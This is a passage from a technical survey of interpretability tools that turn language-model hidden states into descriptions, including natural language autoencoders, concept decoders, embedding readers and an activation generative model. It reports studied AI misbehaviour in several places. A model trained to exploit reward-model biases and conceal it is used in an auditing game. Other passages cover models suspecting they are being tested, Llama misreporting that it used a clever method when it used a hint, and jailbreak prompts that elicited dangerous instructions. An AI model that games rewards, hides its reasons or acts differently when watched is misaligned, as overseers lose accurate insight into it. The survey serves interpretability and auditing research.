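The controls in the previous section compare a reader's answer with something a researcher already knows, such as a fact about an invented person. An open-ended description of a hidden state has no known correct answer to compare it with. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead score a description by how closely the hidden state can be rebuilt from it. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the original vector. Unlike an Activation Oracle, an NLA doesn't need a researcher to choose a question.

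Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both models the subject's architecture. The verbalizer has all of the subject's layers, so it is the same size, while the reconstructor has only those up to the layer that produced the hidden state, about two-thirds of them in most experiments. Because neither model is larger than the subject, the results don't show whether a larger reader would do better. The main subjects were Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose sizes Anthropic has not published.

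### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is a hidden state scaled to length 1, z is a text the verbalizer writes about h, and R(z) is the vector the reconstructor builds from that text. E is the average over many hidden states and texts.

The size of L means little by itself, because hidden states that lie close together are easy to approximate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error of always guessing the average hidden state h̄:

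FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose there are only two hidden states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with an average of (0, 0). The reconstructor rebuilds the first as (0.8, 0.6) and the second as (−0.96, 0.28). The squared errors are 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 and 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, so their mean, L, is 0.24. Always guessing (0, 0) would give an error of 1, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

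### Training the two models

The verbalizer receives h in a fixed prompt, in place of one token's vector. An ordinary copy of the subject writes nonsense from this input because it never received a later layer's hidden state in that position during training. The researchers therefore gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, saved the hidden state at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the summary. The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

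Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, without seeing the hidden states. It was asked for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, so the summaries are guesses about the subject model.

Reinforcement learning then improves both models together. Each step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each hidden state in a batch.
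2. The reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each description. The smaller the squared error, the higher the reward.
3. The verbalizer's weights change to make the better descriptions more probable. If four descriptions of the same state have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more probable and the last less so.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to bring its vectors closer to the originals, as in ordinary regression.

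A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's style close to its warm-start style. Nothing else in the training favours readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the gains slow down as training continues. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Reading also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state.

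### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what a hidden state should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 descriptions went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs of different subjects.

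The researchers expect that a language model given the full input text would do well on all five tests. The scores are useful for tracking an NLA's progress, but they don't show that it finds anything a person couldn't learn from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a stricter test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained NLAs on Qwen3 8B, again with readers built from the subject, and looked for knowledge that the subject has but cannot report. The questions asked for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book, and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3 8B answered them either from the document or from NLA descriptions of four to eight random positions in it. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

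This is one of the few cases where a verbalizer beats a text-only model of the same size. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the verbalizer was trained extensively to describe texts and the text-only model was not. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the documents directly, was much more accurate than either.

### Editing a description to steer the model

If a description captures something the subject uses, editing the description should give a vector that changes the subject's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's hidden state already mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit".

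The researchers changed the description's rabbits to mice, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference of the two vectors:

Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the hidden state at the line break. When the strength was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state with the vector rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

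The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not name any answer. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

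Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a weaker conclusion. Steering puts the new wording's content into the hidden state, so Opus 4.6 might react just as if its prompt had announced a penalty for even numbers. In that case, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards one kind of output.

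### Auditing models

The most practical test was an auditing game. The subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from documents about a fictional Oxford study, that reward models (models that score answers during training) share certain biases. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the subject had learned about the biases.

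According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and without access to the subject's training data. Without an NLA it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect the individual odd behaviours to their common cause, and did not help it find significantly more of them.

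The NLA's training texts did not mention the Oxford study, but both of its models started as copies of the subject and so had already learned about the study. When a description mentions reward-model biases, the idea may therefore come from the hidden state or from the verbalizer's weights. Either source is useful to an auditor, but the result would be stronger evidence about what a particular hidden state contains if a verbalizer built from the original Haiku 3.5 could also describe these biases.

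Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, the descriptions showed such signs in 16% of transcripts, although the model never voiced the suspicion. The rate was below 1% for real conversations. This rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the suspicion, and when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way, so these checks do not establish that the model believes it is being tested.

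### How often the descriptions are false

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 descriptions into claims and check them against the text the subject had processed. About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims giving a specific detail.

Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage never mentioned. This pattern would make sense if the hidden state encoded the general subject and the verbalizer filled in the details.

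Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, because there is no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

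### What a good reconstruction proves

A high FVE shows that the text carries information about where the hidden state lies in activation space, but not that the text is true. In the two-state example, the verbalizer could write "a poem about Korea" for (1, 0) and "a football report" for (−1, 0) when the subject was processing a recipe and a contract. A reconstructor that had learned this convention would rebuild both vectors perfectly from the false descriptions, giving an FVE of 1. Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it.

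Such a convention is a private code between the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information does not depend on the exact wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a different test, which replaces the reconstructor with an evaluator that never trained with the verbalizer.

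These paraphrasing tests would not detect a code that depends on a description's meaning rather than its exact wording. If "a poem about Korea" stands for a recipe, the French translation is still false, but it can be decoded as a recipe just as easily.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how much a single claim in a description affects the reconstruction, using Qwen2.5 7B and a publicly released NLA of the same architecture. In all 320 comparisons, the vector rebuilt from a state's own description was closer to that state than one rebuilt from the description of another conversation. Denamganaï then had a language model change one claim in each description, for instance from trademark to copyright. The vector rebuilt from the original description was closer to the state than the one rebuilt from the altered description only 60.2% of the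 time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

The experiment assumes the original description is true, which is doubtful given how often NLAs confabulate. If the original claim was also false, there was no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than the altered one. The result still shows that changing one detail barely affects the reconstruction, so training does little to make the verbalizer get that detail right.

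The score also doesn't measure most of what the earlier sections called geometry. Rebuilding a vector shows that the text locates one point, but not whether the points form a circle or how far apart two clusters are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot currently provide insight into the geometry of representations.

### Starting from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested the problem directly in a robustness experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, using Anthropic's released code. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another with a warm start on false statements that Claude wrote about each text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text.

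| Measure | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made true claims about eleven times as often as the other. Reconstruction can also improve as descriptions become less accurate. In the ordinary NLA, reinforcement learning raised the FVE while the share of true claims fell by nearly two-thirds.

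Part of the explanation may be the end of each description, which deals with the last token the subject processed. Claude usually quoted this token correctly even when told to write only false statements. An NLA trained on the final paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score. The false claims may also have depended on the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode.

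Training did remove text that was merely useless. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps.

The experiment used one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe for that model. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer was accurate much more often, and its rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training instead of rising, so the steep fall in accuracy may occur only with small models or small training sets. One example is still enough to show that FVE can be high when almost all the claims are false.

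### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing addressed the false claims by changing the reward. After the usual 500 steps on Qwen3 8B, they trained for another 50 using a language model to reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalise false ones. Accuracy rose substantially with little loss on most other tests, although the NLA became less sensitive to injected steering vectors. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it does not directly protect against false claims about the model's reasoning.

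They also gave the verbalizer hidden states from 28 layers at once, plus a learned summary of earlier positions. This helped most with information that is clearest in earlier layers, such as some of the words that fine-tuned versions of Qwen had learned to hide.

Averaged over 12 training runs, scores on every test improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematics answer, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the vector. When it is best to stop training therefore depends on what the auditor wants to find.

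### Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. The cycle runs from hidden state to text and back. Chalnev studied Qwen3 8B, and both readers were fine-tuned copies of it. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of the kinds that train Activation Oracles, instead of Claude's summaries.

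The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, and in a pool of 1,000 hidden states, the one closest to the rebuilt vector was the correct original 95.7% of the time. Yet the descriptions often got details wrong. For a passage in which Alice gave apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Denamganaï later measured the same combination of reliable identification and unreliable detail.

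Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which had only a few thousand weights. A language model answered yes-or-no questions from the description of the last token, while the probes used the hidden state directly. The probes did better on all six tasks.

| Task | Linear probe (%) | Description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of a person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 |
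| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The language score rose to 78.5% after training on multilingual text. In an arithmetic test with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit from the hidden state perfectly, but the descriptions included it only 52% of the time. A description has limited length and must use it for whatever best rebuilds the vector, while a probe can use all of its capacity for one question.

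### Predictive Concept Decoders

Another way to keep a reader's answers faithful to the hidden states is to limit what the reader receives. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a short list of concepts between the hidden states and the language model that answers questions about them. (The lead author is not the Huang who checked GPT-4's explanations of neurons.) The subject model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the decoder was a copy of it with a LoRA adapter, so the two were the same size.

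For each token, an encoder computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

where a is a hidden state with 4,096 entries. W_enc scores it against 32,768 learned directions, the concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns these 16 scores into a vector for the decoder. The two matrices have about 268 million weights in total. The encoder never sees the question, so its concepts have to serve many questions, and a researcher can inspect the 16 that were active when the decoder gave an answer.

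Training again begins without labels. The researchers split 48-token passages into three equal parts. The subject read the first two, the encoder compressed the hidden states from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. This trains the encoder to produce concepts that help predict what comes next, whereas an NLA is trained to produce text from which the hidden state can be rebuilt. In a second stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the subject assumed about a user, such as marital status.

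On two user attributes left out of training, gender and age, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader, which receives the full hidden states. It also did well in several situations unlike its training:

- **Jailbreaks.** The prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When the trick was to present them as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method scored below 30%. On a more complicated trick, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's score.
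- **Secret hints.** Llama received the answer to a question about a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked, it usually claimed to have used a clever method. The decoder without the limit was best at revealing the hint, with LatentQA close behind.
- **Injected concepts.** After the researchers steered Llama's hidden states towards a concept such as oceans, the decoder named it much more often than LatentQA or Llama did.

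The concept list can also support a surprising answer. When the decoder was asked why Llama refused harmful requests, about half of its answers gave legal liability as the reason, while Llama's own answers usually gave safety. A concept whose label mentions legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But the label also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active for reasons unrelated to law.

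The evidence is better for Llama's mistakes in comparing numbers such as 9.11 and 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects these mistakes, which suggests that those neurons help cause them.

Huang and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 9 to 144 million tokens, but not the size of the decoder. More text generally improved the answers, and at 72 million tokens the system began to reveal secret hints through only 16 concepts. Beyond that point, the concepts did not become much easier to interpret. With enough training text, sparse autoencoders that kept 50 directions active had more interpretable concepts than the Predictive Concept Decoder and showed the injected concepts more directly. The Predictive Concept Decoder's advantage is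 therefore more in answering questions than in finding a better set of concepts.

### Verbalizers of other sizes

The NLAs and concept decoders described here all use readers built from the subject. The larger verbalizers were instead trained on questions and answers. Besides the 14-billion-parameter reader described earlier, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes Qwen readers with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The subjects in the study have 4 to 34 billion parameters, so the largest reader is more than twice the size of any of them. Larger readers generally gave better answers, but some of the improvement may again come from facts that the readers already knew.

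A reader's training can matter more than its size, at least among readers no larger than the subject. The table gives scores, before and after preference training, for three of the text inverters that Zhao and colleagues trained on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small.

| Model reconstructing the text | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.473 | 0.587 |
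| Qwen3 4B | 0.411 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.325 | 0.520 |

At first, the larger models did better. After preference training, the 4-billion-parameter model overtook the copy of the subject, even though it had to learn to read another model's coordinates.

An NLA with a verbalizer larger than its subject would need an adapter. A higher FVE alone would not show that the larger verbalizer reads the hidden state better, because better guesses about the preceding text may also help the reconstructor. Researchers would also have to compare how many true claims the larger and smaller verbalizers make.

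## Asking a language model about points in another model's embedding space

*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes an embedding language model (ELM), which takes a vector from another model's embedding space and answers questions about it in words. A vector in that space can represent a whole film or person, or it can be a point that corresponds to nothing real, such as the midpoint between two films. The paper checks descriptions of these hypothetical points with a method similar to the one later used by natural language autoencoders, which turn a description of a hidden state from real text back into a vector.

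The reader was PaLM 2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Google has not published the size of PaLM 2-XS, and the paper doesn't give the size of the text encoder that produced the film vectors. A 2026 repeat on clinical trials, described below, used a reader about 24 times as large as its subject.

### Films and users as vectors

The data came from MovieLens 25M, a public collection of 25 million ratings by 162,541 users of 62,423 films. Tennenholtz and colleagues used two kinds of embedding:

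- A semantic embedding comes from text. A pretrained encoder reads a film's plot descriptions and reviews, and the average of its output vectors is the film's embedding.
- A behavioural embedding comes from ratings alone. A statistical method called matrix factorisation gives each user and each film a vector, chosen so that the dot product of the two predicts the user's rating. For example, a user at (2, 1) would give 4 stars to a film at (2, 0) and 1 star to a film at (0, 1).

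One ELM read the semantic embeddings of films and another read the behavioural embeddings of users. Only the film embeddings came from a neural network.

### Training the reader

The film model learned 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review, inventing a scarier version and comparing two films. PaLM 2-L, a larger model, wrote the target answers from the films' titles. The ELM received the same prompts, but with each title replaced by the film's vector, passed through a small two-layer adapter. The user model learned to write ten bullet points about a user's tastes. PaLM 2-L wrote the targets for this task from five films the user liked and five they disliked.

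Tennenholtz and colleagues trained only the adapter for 20,000 steps, then the whole model for another 300,000. To show why training the adapter first matters, they trained a model to output "one" for the vector (1, 0) and "two" for (0, 1). When they trained all the weights together, the model still gave the same word for both vectors after 100,000 steps. When they trained the adapter first, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

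### Scoring a description without a correct answer

A film that doesn't exist has no true plot to compare with the reader's answer. Semantic consistency avoids this problem by embedding the answer:

SC(o, w) = cos(P(o), w)

Here w is the vector the reader received, o is the text it wrote, and P(o) is the vector that the original encoder produces for that text.

Behavioural consistency tests whether a user's written profile predicts their film ratings. A separate model ranks films by how well they match the profile, and the score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the user's own. If the user's order is A, B, C and the model's is A, C, B, the score is 0.5.

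The table gives selected results for real films held out of training. The last column is the average judgement of 100 human raters, from 0 to 1, on whether the answer fitted the plot.

| Task | Semantic consistency | Behavioural consistency | Fits the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch to a producer | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Summary | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Sadder version | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Plot combining two films | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
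| Similarities and differences of two films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Features shared by two neighbouring films | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The last two rows show that consistency is a poor measure of truth. The same is true of the reconstruction score of natural language autoencoders. Raters mostly rejected the comparisons of two films, though these scored 0.86 for semantic consistency, and mostly accepted the lists of shared features, which scored 0.77.

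Semantic consistency has one advantage over the autoencoders' score, because the encoder was never trained with the reader and the two could not learn a private code. Tennenholtz and colleagues also suggest using consistency as a training reward, but a reader trained that way might learn wording that raises the score without being true.

### The midpoint of two films

The test of points between films used midpoints between the vector for *Forrest Gump* and those of other films. At the midpoint with *I, Robot*, the ELM described a kind, naive man with an intellectual disability in a small South Carolina town. He repairs a robot from a crashed spaceship and hides it from a government agent.

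The ELM's midpoint descriptions had higher semantic consistency than those of PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, which received the films' titles and one example of an ELM answer. The comparison favours the ELM because it had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps on similar texts. For other mixtures of the two films, consistency remained high but tended to fall as the point moved away from both.

A high score at a midpoint doesn't show that the reader described a mixture, because describing only one of the two films can also score high. Suppose film A is at (1, 0) and film B is at (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. The midpoint is (0.8, 0.4), and its cosine similarity with either film is 0.89. A reader that perfectly described only film A would therefore score 0.89. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the score for perfectly describing only one of them is √((1 + c)/2),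 which is still 0.81 when c is 0.3.

Fluency is even weaker evidence, because a language model can write fluently about almost any input. In the model's text about the *I, Robot* midpoint, the hero is called Charlie Baileygates, the name of Jim Carrey's character in the comedy *Me, Myself & Irene*. Either the midpoint lies near that film or the language model supplied the name itself.

If a description's own embedding falls close to the midpoint between two films, then at least some text belongs in that region. *Embedding-Aligned Language Models* (2024) discusses whether such text exists, under the name "realizability". But the closeness may result from how the encoder averages its outputs. A text that gives half of each film's plot would probably land near the midpoint, whatever the space between the films is like. The reading model was also trained to combine two films into one plot, as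 one of its 24 tasks, although it received their vectors separately.

### Moving a film or a user along a concept

Tennenholtz and colleagues also moved vectors in the direction of a concept such as "funny". They took each direction from the weights of a linear classifier trained on the tags that MovieLens users gave to films.

In one example, the profile written for training described a user who disliked comedies and enjoyed dark films. After the researchers moved the user's vector towards "funny", the ELM wrote that the user liked humour and disliked overly dark films. The paper doesn't compare this second profile with what the ELM wrote for the original vector, so some of the change may be ordinary error.

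Semantic consistency generally fell as Tennenholtz and colleagues moved a film's vector further, but behavioural consistency rose as they moved a user's vector further. They suggest that extreme tastes are easier to predict, because someone who likes almost nothing but comedies has a simple ranking. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the ELM read the moved vectors better.

### A control for blending

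To tell whether a midpoint description reflects the encoder's space or the reader's ability to blend, researchers could create an empty region whose real contents they know:

1. Choose a region of the embedding space and remove every film in it from the reader's training data.
2. Find pairs of remaining films whose midpoint falls close to one of the removed films.
3. Have the reader describe the midpoint, and count the details that are true of the removed film but of neither film in the pair.
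4. Give descriptions of the pair to a text-only model of the same size and training, ask it to combine them, and count the same details.

Suppose the pair is a war drama and an office comedy, and the removed film is a satire about army surgeons. A blend of the pair would have soldiers and jokes, but no particular reason to include surgery. If the reader's output includes such details more often than the text-only model's does, the position of the midpoint must have provided information that the two films did not.

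The researchers could train a second reader on the same vectors, shuffled among the films. Its descriptions of midpoints would show how fluent a reader can be when the vectors' positions are unrelated to the films.

### Clinical trials

In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the midpoint test with open models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to read a 335-million-parameter encoder's embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts. None of its five training tasks involved combining two trials.

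Across the training set-ups, semantic consistency ranged from 0.80 to 0.83 for midpoints and from 0.83 to 0.87 for real abstracts. Training the adapter first was optional. With 1.2 million examples, it raised the score on real abstracts only from 0.86 to 0.87 and doubled the training time.

Two medically trained members of the team then saw pairs of abstracts, one real and one that the reader had written from a midpoint. They mistook the generated abstract for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o made the same mistake 40% of the time for midpoints and 39% for abstracts reconstructed from real embeddings. Because the rate was nearly the same whether or not the vector belonged to a real trial, the abstracts' plausibility probably comes from the reader's skill at writing them.

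Plausible abstracts could also be wrong. On real embeddings, the same reader had a semantic consistency of 0.86, but a language model judging whether the reconstructions described the same trial gave them an average score of only 0.34 out of 1. One reconstruction changed the number of patients from 463 to 1,000.

The midpoint texts look like blends. The reader generated one for the point halfway between a trial on preventing depression in teenagers and a trial on pharmacists managing high blood pressure. It describes a psychological treatment for depression and missed medication in patients with high blood pressure.

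Moving an embedding along a direction for age may be a better test of geometry, because a blend and an intermediate point should produce different trials. A blend of a trial on children and a trial on older adults would include both groups, while an intermediate point would produce a trial on adults of ages in between. When Ondov and colleagues moved embeddings part of the way, some of the generated trials had intermediate ages, while others were at one extreme or the other. But they recorded only the average age for each trial, so a trial that included both children and older adults could also have counted as intermediate.

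They also compared readers of different sizes, all larger than the encoder.

| Reader | Semantic consistency, real abstracts | Midpoint abstracts GPT-4o took for real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.76 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 29 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.81 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 40 |

The larger Gemma 3 model did better than the smaller one on both measures. This is direct evidence that a larger reader helps with a small subject, although better writing may explain much of the gain in the last column. Llama's lead is harder to attribute to size because Llama belongs to a different model family.

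### Midpoints between hidden states

Two recent papers also average embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) decodes points between sentence embeddings. The point halfway between "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" decodes to "I like to walk in the park", which takes its verb from the second sentence and its place from the first. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) averages two examples in a language model's embedding space and has the same model write out the result as new training data.

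In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested points between the input vectors of two words, such as "apples" and "bananas". They found that language models, including Llama 3 8B, treat such a point as a meaningful concept distinct from both words. They used each model's own answers and no second network.

Hidden states deeper in a language model may not vary so smoothly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved a hidden state in small steps from one prompt's value to another's and measured the effect on the model's final hidden state. Its "stable regions" are parts of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes real hidden states as robust to small disturbances. The midpoint between two hidden states may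 therefore fall inside one of these regions and have the same effect as a state near one end of the line between them.

A point between two vectors may also produce unnatural output. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B in a straight line between two answers, unrelated words sometimes became more probable near the midpoint than any of the sensible answers. They also trained a small video model to predict images of a car on a hill. When they steered it to the midpoint between the vectors for two positions, it drew the car blurred or in an ambiguous place. A reader trained to write fluent descriptions could easily hide this fault by describing a car somewhere on the hill.

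The closest repeat on the hidden states of language models is *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Its subjects had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the verbalizers were the same size as their subjects. Its analogy test, mentioned earlier, used combinations of three words' hidden states, such as

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

The weights here are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1 like the two weights of ½ in a midpoint, but the result can lie well outside the region between the three states. At the words' own positions, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word. In cases where the verbalizer never produced the answer from the third word's state alone, it produced it from the combined vector 77% to 82% of the time.

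An analogy has a correct answer, so this test is stricter than checking whether a made-up film is consistent with its vector. But the test covers only isolated words, and it doesn't involve midpoints or larger readers. No study seems to have asked a larger reader to describe midpoints between a language model's hidden states and then converted the descriptions back into vectors to check them. The reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder could do the conversion, though a reconstructor that had never trained with the reader would make the check more independent.

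## A generative model trained on the hidden states of Llama 1B

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a network that learns which points in a model's activation space real inputs produce. An embedding language model, by contrast, can write fluently about a point even if no real input would produce it. The GLP outputs vectors instead of words, and it is the closest existing work to mapping a smaller network's geometry with a larger one.

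Luo and colleagues mainly studied Llama 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 entries. They ran it on web text, saved one billion hidden states from a middle layer, and trained GLPs with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters on them. Only the two largest GLPs have more parameters than Llama 1B. They also trained a GLP with 3.4 billion parameters on hidden states from Llama 8B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

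A GLP works in the subject's own coordinates, so it needs no adapter. It is a stack of multi-layer perceptrons without attention, because it processes one hidden state at a time.

### Flow matching

GLPs learn to turn random noise into realistic hidden states by flow matching, a version of diffusion. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a real hidden state z₀ and a random noise vector ε with the same number of entries.
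2. Choose a random t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
3. Give the network z_t and t, and have it predict the velocity u = ε − z₀, which is how fast and in which direction the mixture moves as t increases.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared distance between the prediction and u.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries. The first follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is always 0, so all real states lie on a line. If z₀ = (2, 0), ε = (0, 1) and t = 0.25, the mixture is (1.5, 0.25) and the velocity is (−2, 1). A network that predicted this velocity exactly could recover the real state by moving back to t = 0, since (1.5, 0.25) − 0.25 × (−2, 1) = (2, 0).

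Usually the network can't do this, because many pairs of state and noise give the same mixture. Its best prediction is their average velocity, as *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about z₀, so the best prediction points towards the average of all real states, (0, 0). Following that prediction all the way in one step would produce (0, 0) every time.

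To generate a varied set of states, the GLP therefore takes many small steps and predicts a new velocity û at each one:

z_t′ = z_t + û(z_t, t) × (t′ − t)

where t′ is slightly smaller than t. As t falls, the mixture depends less on noise and the predictions become more specific. In the example, a perfect network taking tiny steps would turn the noise (0.8, −1.3) into (0.8, 0), which is on the line. For Llama 8B, about 20 steps were enough for generated states to look like real ones in a plot of the first two principal components.

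### How realistic the generated states are

The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. In one dimension, it is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. If the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.8, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

| Source of the vectors compared with Llama 1B's hidden states | Parameters | Fréchet distance |
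|---|---|---|
| GLP, 3 layers | 0.5 billion | 0.68 |
| GLP, 6 layers | 0.9 billion | 0.61 |
| GLP, 12 layers | 1.7 billion | 0.55 |
| GLP, 24 layers | 3.3 billion | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 0.1 billion | 1.99 |
| Other real hidden states | – | 0.22 |

The last row shows the lowest distance a model could be expected to reach, since even two samples of real states differ slightly. Measured from that baseline, the error fell by about a third, from 0.46 for the smallest GLP to 0.31 for the largest. All four trained on the same billion states, so this is direct evidence that a larger GLP learns the distribution better. The gains shrank as the models grew, though, and the last doubling in size lowered the distance by only 0.02.

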